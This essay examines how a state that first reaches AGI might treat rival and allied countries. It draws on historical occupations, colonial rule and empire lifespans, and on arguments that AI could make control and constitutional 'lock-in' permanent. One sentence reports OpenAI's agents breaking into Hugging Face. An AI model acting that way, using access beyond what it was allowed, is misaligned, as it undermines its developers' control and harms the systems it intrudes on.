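A dominant state might hold back because it had promised to. The United States has pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example in the UN Charter. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. A government that breaks its word normally risks punishment at home and abroad. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if they gained from it, and other countries can only punish a state that will still need something from them. Patell and Guest think the state would still lose something by breaking its word, because a country that could peacefully outgrow every other country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant. They doubt that this would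 be enough on its own.

Moral conviction has sometimes led states to spend more. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8% of national income a year for 60 years, six times the share in the aid example. The campaign largely helped people who had no votes and could do nothing for Britain in return. Kaufmann and Pape give much of the credit to religious campaigners whose support governments needed in Parliament.

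Security is probably the most serious motive for domination, because even a kind government could have it. If a superintelligence can design cheap weapons that nobody can defend against, the dominant state will want to stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. It would have to inspect data centres, control chips and perhaps supervise research everywhere, for as long as the danger lasted. People living under these controls might be prosperous and well treated, but they couldn't choose which technologies their country developed.

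Ideology and the desire for status can push in the same direction. A government that is sure of its values may see no harm in spreading them, and Rendall and colleagues note that Donald Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also describe a more hopeful possibility, in which rapid growth eases tensions, encourages liberal reforms and makes countries fight less over scarce resources. This could help with conflicts over oil or farmland, but not with a desire to rank above everyone else, because growth cannot put every country on top.

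### Aschenbrenner's offer to defeated rivals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, proposed a settlement with the losers in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wants the United States and its democratic allies to reach superintelligence first, ideally with a lead of about two years. Once it is clear that they will win, they would offer not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries, and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, the losers would accept safety rules and limits on who may have the technology.

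His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and got help with peaceful nuclear technology. He notes that American military power ultimately backs the regime. In the 1968 treaty the nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they still have thousands of warheads. Any member can at least leave the treaty with three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003, whereas a rival that had given up AI could hardly rebuild its programme if the dominant state objected.

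Aschenbrenner argues for making the offer before the race is over because a rival that expects to lose everything might attack American data centres while it still can. The deal would give it a reason not to, and he thinks it would accept because it would know that it couldn't win. But the danger that makes the offer worthwhile is temporary. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the United States would be offering payments in a dangerous year, and the Chinese would have good reason to ask what would happen in the safe years that followed.

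Patell and Guest explain why such an offer would be hard to believe. A government that intended to keep its word would make it, but so would one that meant to betray its rivals later, since both want to avoid a preemptive attack. Rivals can therefore learn little from the offer about which kind of government is making it. Intentions can also change, because the next president may want different things, or the same president may want more once more is possible. Patell and Guest add that a rival may doubt that the United States will gain a decisive advantage or keep it for long. In that case a modest assurance could be enough to prevent a war, though it would be much less useful to people who had to live under the dominant state afterwards.

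*Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) rejects the adversarial strategy behind the plan and argues that cooperation with China would serve American interests better. Aschenbrenner calls hopes of an international safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could gain a huge lead by breaking it in secret. The same worry could undermine his own deal. If cheating is so easy and valuable, the dominant state would have to watch the losing states very closely, which would be hard to call non-interference.

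### The Vassal's Wager

Allies of the eventual winner might expect better terms than its rivals. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by Alex Amadori and co-authors, describes a "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power that can't compete supports a superpower and hopes to be treated well afterwards.

For a middle power to succeed by relying on a patron, the patron must reach superintelligence first, keep it under control, avoid a devastating war on the way, and then keep its promises. Suppose the first three steps have chances of 60%, 80% and 80%, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. The middle power then has about a 38% chance of ending up with a victorious patron. If that patron has a 70% chance of keeping its promises, the chance of success falls to about 27%. These numbers are invented, but even fairly optimistic ones give a low overall chance.

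Amadori and co-authors' main criticism is that a client would have "absolutely no recourse" if its patron broke its promises or violated its sovereignty. The criticism applies even if all of this goes well, because the deterrents that protect small countries today, such as a rival power to turn to, would be gone.

The London think tank Chatham House offers the United Arab Emirates as a counterexample. The country depends on American technology, but it used its money, energy and geopolitical position to win a place in the US data-centre network and access to advanced models. Chatham House calls it a valued partner rather than a vassal. That seems right for now, because American companies want Gulf energy and the Emirates could turn to China if the terms got worse. Both advantages could shrink if the United States won the race to AGI and could build energy plants wherever it liked.

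Aligning with a leading state could therefore benefit a country for years before it went wrong. The benefits could also last if AI stopped improving before it could automate AI research. Amadori and co-authors find that case harder to predict because access to the best AI would no longer decide everything. They still expect middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automate much of their economies.

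Neutrality may be no safer than allying with a superpower, because a neutral country would face the same victor without having earned its gratitude. A middle power could instead demand lasting protections in exchange for its help. Protections that the superpower can't easily remove are worth more than a promise of friendship. The Forethought newsletter suggests, for example, AI designed to refuse orders to crush middle powers.

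### Democracy, dictatorship or coup

A democratic dominant state is the best of the three cases for foreigners, because some people inside it can speak for them. Immigrants vote and care about the countries they left. Churches, charities and newspapers can campaign, as the opponents of the slave trade did, and courts can sometimes stop a government from breaking its own laws. Voters may also be kinder than their governments. In a 2010 American poll, the typical respondent guessed that foreign aid took 25% of the federal budget, when it actually took about 1%, and thought 10% would be appropriate.

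But an elected government also closed USAID. An election can replace a generous government with a hostile one, and foreigners have no say in the result. The race to AGI could also damage the democracy that wins it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) names the undermining of liberal democracy as one of three dangers in an American race to superintelligence, alongside great-power war and loss of control.

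A dictator with AGI would need less from his own people than any ruler before him. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police, AI that checks every citizen for dissent, and near-perfect lie detectors. Because the machines would obey one leader, he would not have to fear an army or appease a crowd. If he treated his own citizens this way, foreigners could hope for even less, because nobody could campaign for them and no court would rule against him.

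A dictator who controlled AGI would not necessarily govern the whole world. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and allows that even with superintelligence it might leave other countries alone. A dictator who only wanted safety at home could be easier for other countries to live with than a democracy that wanted to reform everybody. He might also keep a promise for longer, since he wouldn't face an election. But the treatment of foreigners would depend on one person's wishes, and later on his successor's. He could also see free countries as a threat simply because his own people could see how people there lived.

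In the third case, a small group seizes power in the country that built AGI. In the past, such a group needed soldiers to follow its orders and officials to keep the country running, and coups often failed because they refused. Obedient AI could do both jobs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that it isn't clear whether a state that won an AI race could stay stable internally. If it couldn't, its own citizens might lose the right to vote.

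A nurse in Ohio would then be in much the same position as a nurse in Portugal. Both could be well off, but neither could remove the people who decided how she lived. The important division would be between people with access to the ruling group, including some foreigners, and everyone else. Lechuga López and Lara expect rich and well-connected people in poor countries to stay part of the global economy while their poorer neighbours are shut out, so a mine owner in Zambia might do better than a schoolteacher in Texas.

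Nationality could still matter in such a world, but it is hard to say whether the ruling group would treat its own citizens better or worse than foreigners. It might favour them, since most of its friends and relatives would live in its own country and it might want to be liked there. But it might also watch them more closely than anyone abroad, because they would live closest to its data centres and know the most about how those worked.

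## What past subject populations were granted, and for how long

No state has controlled AGI, but many have ruled foreigners without their consent. Some of those people regained their own government within ten years, some became citizens of the state that conquered them, and some still can't vote in its elections after more than a century.

| People | Legal status | Political voice | Economic position | How long | What ended it |
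|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germans | Under Allied military government, then partly sovereign | Local elections from 1946, national from 1949 | Hunger, then rapid growth | 10 years (1945–55) | Treaties, in return for joining NATO |
| Japanese | Under an American-led occupation | National elections from 1946 | Hunger, then rapid growth | Nearly 7 years (1945–52) | Peace treaty and military alliance |
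| Puerto Ricans | US citizens since 1917 | Own governor, but no vote for president or in Congress | Household income about a third of the US level | 128 years so far | Has not ended |
| American Samoans | US nationals, not citizens | Own governor, but no vote for president or in Congress | Low incomes, but most land stays in Samoan hands | 126 years so far | Has not ended |
| French colonial subjects | A separate penal regime | Almost none before 1945 | Forced labour in many colonies | Penal regime: about 60 years in Algeria | Reform after the Second World War |
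| Koreans under Japan | Japanese subjects without full constitutional rights | None in national politics, unless they moved to Japan | Growth, with most industry in Japanese hands | 35 years (1910–45) | Japan's defeat |
| Rome's Italian allies | Allies who owed Rome soldiers | Own cities, but no vote in Rome | No regular tribute, but a small share of conquered land | Up to about 250 years | Revolt |
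| Rome's provincials | Mostly non-citizens | Own cities, but no vote in Rome | Paid tribute | 169 years in Britain, 452 in Sicily | An emperor's grant in AD 212 |

These cases are well documented and differ widely, but they are not a random sample of conquests because they leave out peoples who lost everything. Carthage, for example, isn't in the table because Rome destroyed the city in 146 BC and sold the survivors as slaves, so nobody was left to bargain over citizenship. Each row is also an average, so it hides differences such as those between a landowner in Seoul under Japanese rule and a Korean conscripted to work in a Japanese coal mine.

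### Why the occupations of 1945 ended early

After Germany surrendered, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union divided it into four zones and governed it directly. Towns in the American zone held elections in January 1946, and West Germans elected a national parliament in 1949. The three western powers kept control of disarmament, foreign policy and some other matters until May 1955, when they gave up nearly all of it. They kept a say over Berlin and reunification until 1991. In Japan, the Americans left the emperor and his ministers in place and gave them orders. American officials drafted a new constitution in about a week in February 1946, and women voted for the first time that April. The occupation ended in April 1952, although the United States kept Okinawa for another twenty years.

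Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains much of this speed. In 1945 Washington ordered its army to take no steps to revive the German economy. By July 1947 the army had new orders that treated a productive Germany as necessary for Europe's recovery. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Washington wanted German soldiers as well. An agreement of 1952 would have restored West German sovereignty once the country joined a planned European army. The French parliament rejected that army in 1954, so the West Germans had to wait for sovereignty until they could join NATO. In effect they got it in return for up to 500,000 soldiers. Japan signed its peace treaty and an agreement to host American bases on the same day.

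The political scientist David Edelstein puts most weight on the rivalry. His 2004 paper *Occupational Hazards* concludes that "unusual geopolitical circumstances" made the difference in Germany and Japan, and that occupations have failed more often than they have succeeded. He compared 24 occupations since the Napoleonic Wars and found that they usually succeed only if they last a long time, but that long occupations tend to provoke nationalist resistance. Long occupations also become unpopular in the occupying country, according to the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*, a summary of his later book. An occupier can escape this dilemma if the population accepts that it needs help, both sides fear the same enemy, and people believe the occupier's promise to leave. According to the blog No Right Turn (2004), Germans, Japanese and Americans mostly agreed about the Soviet threat, whereas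 Iraqis and Americans had no comparable enemy in common.

His sample leaves out colonies and attempts at annexation, according to a summary by the Austrian Ministry of Defence, so it covers only occupiers that meant to leave. Japan meant to keep Korea, and a dominant state might mean to keep control too. He also judges success mainly by whether the occupier got the security it wanted, which is not the same as treating the people it ruled well.

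American values clearly mattered too. In the Atlantic Charter of 1941, the United States and Britain said they wanted no territory from the war. At Yalta in February 1945, before the rivalry with the Soviet Union had hardened, Roosevelt told Stalin that he did not expect to keep American troops in Europe for much more than two years. Germans held their first town elections and Japanese women gained the vote before Washington had decided to build up either country against the Soviets. So the Americans would probably have gone home fairly early even without the rivalry, partly because voters wanted their soldiers back. The rivalry shortened the legal occupation but may have lengthened the military presence, since American troops were still in both countries eighty years later.

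Comparing East and West Germany offers a rough way to separate the effect of superpower rivalry from that of the occupier's values, because the occupiers on both sides faced the same rivalry. Moscow declared East Germany sovereign in 1954, a year before the western powers did the same for West Germany. But Soviet tanks had crushed a workers' uprising in East Germany in 1953, and East Germans had no free national election until 1990. Rivalry seems to explain why both superpowers handed back formal sovereignty within a decade. The occupier's values better explain why only West Germans could choose their government.

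### More than a century without a vote in Washington

Despite its values, the United States did not give everyone under its rule a vote. It took Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and acquired most of what is now American Samoa in 1900. In 1901 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Congress could charge duty on oranges shipped from Puerto Rico to New York because the Constitution did not fully apply to the island. Justice Henry Brown wrote that governing "alien races" by Anglo-Saxon principles "may for a time be impossible". The Court set no limit on that time, and 125 years later this ruling and related ones, known as the Insular Cases, still shape the law of the territories.

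Under these rulings, the Constitution applies fully only in territories that Congress has put on the way to statehood. Congress made Puerto Ricans citizens in 1917 without putting the island on that path. Five years later the Court held that a Puerto Rican editor on trial for criminal libel had no constitutional right to a jury, although he was a citizen. Puerto Ricans have elected their own governor since 1948. They send one delegate to the House of Representatives, who cannot vote on the passage of laws. In 2016, when the island could not pay its debts, Congress created a board of seven presidential appointees that can overrule the elected government on its budget.

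Puerto Ricans' eligibility for some federal benefits depends on where they live. José Luis Vaello Madero received a federal disability benefit in New York and kept receiving it after he moved to Puerto Rico, where residents do not qualify. The government sued to recover about $28,000. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could exclude Puerto Rico from the benefit, partly because most residents pay no federal income tax. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but urged the Court to overrule the Insular Cases, and it has not done so.

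People born in American Samoa have fewer formal rights because they are US nationals rather than citizens. They can live and work in any state, but can't vote there until they naturalise. Some sued for citizenship by birth, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against them. The territory's elected government had opposed the suit because it feared that full constitutional rights would endanger the rules that keep most land in communal ownership and restrict sales to buyers of Samoan descent. A population can therefore have reasons to prefer an inferior status, especially if equality would let rich outsiders buy its land.

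Puerto Rico is poorer than any state but much richer than most of its neighbours, and its people can move to the fifty states. More Puerto Ricans now live there than on the island, and they can vote in federal elections once they register. This makes their position far better than that of people who could not enter the country that ruled them. It also helps explain why the island's status has not changed, since those who most want a vote can move, and most Puerto Ricans have not wanted to break with the United States. A majority chose statehood in a local ballot in November 2024, but only Congress can grant it, and few members lose anything by waiting.

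The Philippines became independent after 48 years of American rule, mainly because influential Americans decided they would be better off without the islands. American sugar and dairy producers wanted tariffs on Philippine goods, and trade unions wanted to keep out Filipino workers. Both groups helped pass a law in 1934 that set a ten-year path to independence and cut immigration from the islands to 50 people a year. By then, Filipinos had campaigned for independence for decades and fought a war for it in which at least 200,000 civilians died, mostly from hunger and disease.

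### Subjects of France and Japan

The *indigénat* was France's separate penal regime for colonial subjects. France codified it in Algeria in 1881 and soon extended it to most of its other colonies. In French West Africa, a local administrator could fine a subject up to 100 francs or jail him for 15 days without trial. Offences included failing to pay tax and showing disrespect to an official, neither of which would have put a Frenchman in jail. The same official could therefore give an order, decide that someone had disobeyed it and punish him. Subjects in many colonies also had to work on roads and plantations.

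A French colonial subject could in theory become a citizen. From 1865 an Algerian Muslim could apply if he gave up Muslim family law, but many saw this as abandoning their religion, and only a few thousand ever did. In four coastal towns of Senegal, Africans already had the vote, though officials disputed whether they were citizens. In 1914 these voters elected Blaise Diagne to the French parliament. France soon badly needed soldiers, and Diagne offered his voters' service on the same terms as French citizens. Parliament confirmed their citizenship in 1916. Millions of other West Africans, many of whom also fought, remained subjects for another thirty years.

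Their position changed quickly after the Second World War. African soldiers had made up a large part of de Gaulle's army, and in 1945 France let the colonies elect a few members of the assembly that was writing its new constitution. By May 1946 France had ended the *indigénat*, banned forced labour and extended citizenship to all its subjects. The law banning forced labour was named after Félix Houphouët-Boigny, one of the new African members. Even a few seats helped end practices that had lasted for generations, which is a reason not to dismiss partial representation.

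France gave Algerian Muslims citizenship but not equal votes. The assembly created in 1947 had 60 seats for roughly a million people, mostly Europeans, and 60 for about eight million Muslims. Officials also rigged the elections for the Muslim seats. A war for independence began in 1954 and ended French rule in 1962, after 132 years.

Japan annexed Korea in 1910. A governor-general, always a general or an admiral, held nearly all power there. For most of the first decade, courts could order flogging for Koreans but not for Japanese. After huge independence protests in 1919, in which troops and police killed at least hundreds of people, the Japanese government ended flogging and allowed some Korean newspapers. It closed the main ones in 1940. The economy grew fairly fast, but by then Japanese owners held about nine-tenths of the capital in manufacturing. Political rights depended on residence,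 as they do for Puerto Ricans today. Koreans in Korea could not vote for the national parliament, but from 1925 a Korean man who moved to Japan could, and Tokyo voters elected a Korean member in 1932.

Japan began to conscript Korean men in 1944. In April 1945, with the war nearly lost, its parliament passed a law giving Korea a few seats, but Japan surrendered before any election took place. By then Koreans had been subjects for 35 years, and they came close to representation only when Japan needed them as soldiers. After the surrender, Soviet and American forces occupied the two halves of Korea until 1948, and it is still divided.

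### When citizenship came too late to matter much

Rome's Italian allies had supplied perhaps half of its army for generations, but they did not share equally in the land and power that the army won. They also had no protection against Roman officials. The reformer Gaius Gracchus told of a consul whose wife wanted to bathe in the men's baths at Teanum, an allied town. She thought the attendants were too slow to clear them, so the consul had the town's leading magistrate stripped and flogged. A Roman citizen could have appealed against such a punishment.

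In 91 BC a Roman politician, Livius Drusus, proposed making Rome's Italian allies citizens, and was murdered. Many of the allies then went to war. Rome offered citizenship in 90 BC to those who had stayed loyal or would stop fighting, and soon to most of the others. The census count of citizens rose from about 395,000 in 115 BC to 910,000 in 70 BC. The traditional view is that the allies fought to become Romans, but the historian Henrik Mouritsen argues that many of them wanted to be free of Rome, and that later Roman writers mistook the outcome for the aim. If he is right, Rome won them over with equality because it couldn't easily hold them by force.

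The new citizens gained protection from arbitrary punishment, but their votes counted for less than those of the old citizens. Rome first put them into a few voting groups where they could not outnumber the old citizens, and they won equal treatment only after several more years of conflict. Everyone also had to vote in person in Rome, which few farmers from southern Italy could do. About sixty years later the republic became a monarchy, and in AD 14 the emperor Tiberius moved the election of magistrates from the people to the Senate, so the allies' descendants, like other ordinary citizens, no longer chose them.

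The Roman emperor Caracalla made nearly all free people in the empire citizens in AD 212. Egyptians had then been under Roman rule for 241 years and Sicilians for 452. The historian Cassius Dio, who hated Caracalla, wrote that he did it to collect more inheritance tax, which only citizens paid. By then citizenship protected people less than it once had. Courts distinguished between the upper and lower classes, and could flog a poor citizen or send him to the mines for a crime for which they would only have exiled a rich one. A dominant state could likewise grant legal equality after that status had lost most of its value.

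### How long empires last

Few empires have lasted as long as Rome. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) examines the distribution of lifespans for 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600, using data from the political scientist Rein Taagepera. The mean lifespan was about 220 years. Just over half of the empires lasted 130 years or less, while Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted about a thousand (data reprinted in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*).

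The lifespans roughly fit an exponential distribution, in which the chance that an empire lasts at least *t* years is

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−t/220)

Under this distribution, an empire's age does not affect how much longer it is likely to last. Whether it is new or three centuries old, it has about a 96% chance of lasting another ten years and a 71% chance of lasting another 75, which is long enough to outlive its adult subjects.

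In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) repeated the test with 168 states from the last five thousand years. He found the same kind of distribution, with a mean of 298 years and a median of 210, which raises the chance of lasting another 75 years to about 78%. He also measured each empire's size by how many of today's countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their largest size and stayed there until they collapsed, so their subjects might have had no warning. Longer-lived ones usually shrank during the last fifth of their existence.

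Other researchers disagree about the effect of age. According to Resilience, a study of two larger databases found that the risk of a state ending rises for its first two centuries and then levels off. All these results depend on what counts as one empire. Arbesman's list gives Rome 400 years and the Byzantine Empire 350, but Ciliberti's database treats them as a single state that lasted more than 1,000 years. Ciliberti also repeats the historian Susan Reynolds's warning that the word "empire" covers states with very little in common.

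An empire's lifespan is also a poor measure of how long its subjects stay subordinate. Egypt passed from Persian to Ptolemaic to Roman to Byzantine rule. All four empires are on Arbesman's list, and when each one ended, most Egyptians came under another ruler. By contrast, Rome's Italian allies became citizens more than five centuries before the western empire fell.

### Harm that outlasted the rule

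A population can also stay poorer long after its legal status improves. From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the *mita*, Spain made more than 200 communities in what are now Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, some up to 1,000 kilometres away. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) asked whether the *mita* still affected people almost 200 years after it ended.

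She compared districts just inside the boundary of the *mita* with districts just outside it. The comparison only works if the two sides were alike beforehand, so she used a stretch of the boundary in the southern Peruvian Andes where they were similar in altitude and ethnic make-up. Shortly before the *mita* began, Spanish officials had also assessed how much tax each district could pay, and their figures were similar on both sides. Any large difference today would probably come from the *mita* or from something it caused.

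In 2001, household consumption was about 25% lower in the former *mita* districts. In 2005, their schoolchildren were about 6 percentage points more likely to be stunted, in a region where about 40% of children were stunted. These districts also had fewer roads, and many more of their people grew food mainly for themselves.

In her explanation, she gives some credit to large landowners. Spain kept big private estates out of the *mita* districts to stop them competing with the mines for workers. Outside the boundary, landowners built up estates with workers attached to them. These landowners had secure property and political connections, and they lobbied for roads that small farmers still use, though they did not mean to help the poor. Inside the boundary, most land belonged to communities. After independence, Peru abolished communal ownership without giving peasants titles they could enforce,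 and outsiders seized much of the land. So part of the harm came from an independent government, after Spanish rule had ended.

The evidence for a lasting effect has since weakened. Neighbouring districts resemble one another for many reasons, so about a thousand households in 52 districts provide much less independent information than the same number of unrelated households would. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, generated pairs of unrelated maps and tested whether one predicted the other. Without a correction for nearness, 38% of the tests showed a seemingly significant link, compared with the expected 5% or so. They then re-examined 30 studies of how the distant past affects the present. With their correction, Dell's result had a p-value of 0.19, meaning a difference at least as large would appear about 19% of the time even if the *mita* had no effect.

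Conley and Kelly stress that this does not prove there was no effect, because the data may be too weak to settle the question. Dell had already reported that her consumption estimate was imprecise when she allowed for location in the most flexible way, although its size hardly changed. Because districts on both sides of the boundary were under Spanish rule, the result estimates only what forced mining added to the other harms of conquest, not how rich Peru would be if Spain had never come.

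Haiti shows the same kind of delay. Its enslaved people defeated France and declared independence in 1804. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs to compensate former colonists for their losses, including the people they had owned. France later reduced the sum, but Haiti had to borrow to pay it and did not clear the last of the related loans until 1947, 143 years after independence.

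### What ended subordination

Rulers usually gave way for several reasons at once, and many of the cases were connected. Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960 alone, after a world war had weakened the European powers and other colonies had already left, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to seventeen. Even so, five causes recur: revolt, cost to the ruler, opposition at home, rival powers, and the ruler's need for labour or soldiers.

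Revolts seldom succeeded on the battlefield. The Haitians won outright, but Rome crushed the Jewish revolts that began in AD 66 and 132. Even a failed revolt could win concessions, as in Korea after 1919, or make a country too expensive to hold. The French army had largely beaten the Algerian guerrillas in the field by 1960, but in January 1961 about 75% of voters in a French referendum approved self-determination for Algeria.

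Equality could also be expensive for the ruling country. The historian Frederick Cooper describes how African workers, once they were French citizens, went on strike for the wages and family allowances that French workers received. Governments in Paris found these demands hard to refuse because they had defended the empire by saying that everyone in it was French. Cooper argues that the prospect of paying for equality made these governments more willing to accept African independence. A ruler that grants rights may therefore later prefer to give up control of its subjects rather than pay for what those rights imply.

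Opposition within the ruling country helped subject populations whether or not it came from sympathy. In 1974 Portuguese army officers, tired of more than a decade of fighting in Africa, overthrew the dictatorship, and Portugal's African colonies were independent by the end of 1975. The American sugar producers and trade unions who wanted Philippine independence acted out of self-interest, and they got results sooner than the Americans who had opposed annexation on principle in 1898.

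A rival or a stronger ally could force a ruling country to give up a territory. Japan lost Korea because other powers defeated it in war. After the Netherlands tried to reconquer Indonesia, the United States threatened to cut off Dutch Marshall Plan aid, and the Dutch recognised Indonesian independence in 1949. The United States acted partly because it feared that a long war would drive Indonesians towards communism. This kind of pressure requires an outside power strong enough to apply it, and the result may not be what the inhabitants want.

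Military service was the most regular route to rights for people who stayed inside an empire. Rome gave citizenship to provincial soldiers who had served for 25 years in its auxiliary forces, well before Caracalla extended it to everyone else. Diagne's voters and the West Germans also gained rights because the powers ruling them needed soldiers, and the Koreans almost did. But soldiers could lose this leverage as soon as the fighting was over. In December 1944, French troops at Thiaroye, near Dakar, killed at least 35 West African soldiers who were demanding their back pay. The West Africans had fought for France and been German prisoners of war.

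A ruler's need for labour helped subjects less reliably, because the ruler could often take the work by force. Enslaved Haitians produced great wealth for France and got no rights until they revolted. Spain depended on Andean miners for nearly 240 years, and abolished the *mita* only when the silver had run out.

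## Whether AI would make subordination last longer

AGI would weaken most of what ended subordination in the past, so a dominant state might keep control for much longer than earlier empires did. But AGI might also speed up political change, so control that would once have lasted two centuries could end within decades.

### Revolts against an army of machines

A revolt often needs help from the soldiers and police whose job is to stop it. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. It found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeded, meaning that they achieved their goal within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the outcome. Among campaigns that the government tried to crush by force, large-scale defections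 by soldiers or police more than quadrupled the chance of success.

In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators (Chenoweth, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, 2020). An autonomous weapon would shoot if its controllers told it to. The controllers could still refuse, but a government would need far fewer controllers than it now needs soldiers, and could choose them for their loyalty.

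Even today, protesters can't count on soldiers changing sides. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to cause more defections than violent ones, but found no significant difference. They also warn that their data may make nonviolent campaigns look more successful than they are, because governments crush some movements so early that nobody records them. People in losing states would have a further disadvantage, because a movement may have less leverage over opponents who differ from it in language, religion or culture, as Stephan and Chenoweth suggest in a footnote. A Serbian policeman might see his neighbour in a crowd of protesters, which is unlikely to happen to an American drone operator watching a crowd in Nairobi.

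In a client state, the police might still be local people, who could change sides and bring down their government. The patron would then decide whether to accept the result. Soviet tanks saved the East German government in 1953, but in 1989 Soviet troops stayed in their barracks and the government fell. AGI would make it much easier for a patron to intervene as the Soviet Union did in 1953.

AI can also stop a revolt before it starts. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that local unrest in China led officials to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Early repression also makes military defections less likely, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). If no crowd forms, soldiers don't have to decide whether to shoot at it. Distance also offers less protection than it used to. ECNL's *How AI is powering transnational repression* describes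 governments using AI to monitor and intimidate journalists and activists who live abroad. A dominant state could watch a foreign population in the same way without stationing police there.

Revolts were already failing more often before anyone had AGI. Up to 65% of nonviolent campaigns for revolution or independence succeeded in the 1990s. Between 2010 and 2019, less than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones did. In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed the movements, which had become smaller and relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. The average campaign's peak participation fell from 2.7% of the country's population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. In *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025), Chenoweth attributed the decline at least partly to technology that favours autocrats. If that is right, movements in losing states would find the decline harder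 to reverse, because better tactics would not remove their opponent's lead in AI.

Democracy movements can use AI too. The Ash Center's *AI for Democracy Movements* reports on a workshop about how AI could strengthen them. AI might help a small group translate leaflets, check rumours or plan a strike. That would make a difference against a government that still needed human police and workers, but much less against one that needed neither.

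### Cheaper control and fewer people to object

Rulers have often left because staying cost too much. The US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgents mentions 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 residents as a common minimum. At that ratio, a ruler would need 200,000 to hold the hypothetical nurse's country of ten million. An American soldier in Afghanistan cost very roughly $1 million a year, so a force of that size would cost $200 billion a year. If robots could do the same job for $20,000 a year each, the force would cost $4 billion a year, and no conscripts would die.

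That would also remove much of the opposition inside the dominant state. French voters grew tired of the war in Algeria and Portuguese officers of their wars in Africa, and in both cases people from the ruling country were doing the fighting. The American unions that supported Philippine independence wanted to protect their members' jobs, which AGI might have taken anyway. The remaining opposition would be mostly moral, like the opposition that drove Britain's campaign against the slave trade. These opponents might succeed more easily, because voters in a very rich state would lose almost nothing by releasing a foreign country, but they would have to persuade those voters that release was safe.

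Losing states would also have no rival power to turn to. Stephan and Chenoweth found that open support from a foreign state more than tripled a campaign's chance of success against a repressive opponent, while international sanctions had no effect. According to Chenoweth, outside support for armed groups fell sharply after the Soviet Union broke up because the two superpowers no longer competed by arming each other's enemies. Yet nonviolent campaigns did best in the 1990s, when the United States had no equal, so the absence of a rival doesn't always hurt popular movements. Few of those campaigns, however, opposed the United States itself.

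Once AI could do their work, people in the losing states could no longer gain leverage by withholding it. But a ruler that gets nothing from its subjects also has less reason to keep controlling them. Spain abolished the *mita*, the forced-labour draft that supplied its Andean silver mines, when the silver ran out. A state that controlled foreigners for profit might let them go once its robots could do the work, but one that controlled them because it feared what they might build would still have that reason to control them.

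### Goals that never change

So far this suggests that subordination would last longer, but not forever. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go further in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), arguing that AGI would let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years. AGI might remove three obstacles that stopped earlier rulers from doing this: they died, their successors wanted different things, and officials quietly ignored orders.

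A written constitution leaves out most of what its writers meant, whereas a trained AI could store a very detailed understanding of it. The AI consists of numbers, and computers can copy numbers exactly. Over centuries some of the stored bits would get corrupted, but anyone with several copies can compare them and restore the version that most of them agree on. Take an AI with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, and suppose every bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year. A single copy would gain about 16 million errors a year. With three copies, checked and repaired once a year, a bit comes out wrong only if it flips in at least two of them, which would happen to about 48 bits. With five copies, one wrong bit would get through about every 6,000 years. (This assumes that the copies fail independently, so they should not all be in the same building.)

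William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains how a dominant state could govern by such a record. It would train an AI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then build all police and military robots to obey the constitution, accept this AI's rulings, and stop anyone from making robots that would not do the same. The goals of these systems might drift as they learned from experience, so the state could load the original AI and ask it whether they still followed the constitution as originally understood.

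Storage is the easiest part. Enforcement requires AI that reliably does what its makers intend, and in 2026 leading developers could not guarantee that, as OpenAI learned when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Interpretation may be a lasting problem. If the original AI never learns anything new, it may not understand a dispute about an invention made 500 years later. If someone teaches it about the invention, the teaching may change the AI, or the teacher may slant the facts. Nobody knows how large this problem would be.

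Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he called this a weakness in his own case and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and his co-authors later made the technical argument in detail. Their paper gives good reason to think that permanent rule is possible, but it leaves open whether anybody would want it or manage to set it up.

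They also use "lock-in" more broadly than most people do. They call a feature of the world locked in once its long-run outcome is much less uncertain, even if it keeps changing in the meantime. A victory by the United States rather than China could count, even if the winner's government later changed completely. For people in a losing state, it matters a great deal which features are locked in. A constitution that gave foreigners equal rights could be just as durable as one that excluded them, so some proposals would use the same technology to enforce treaties.

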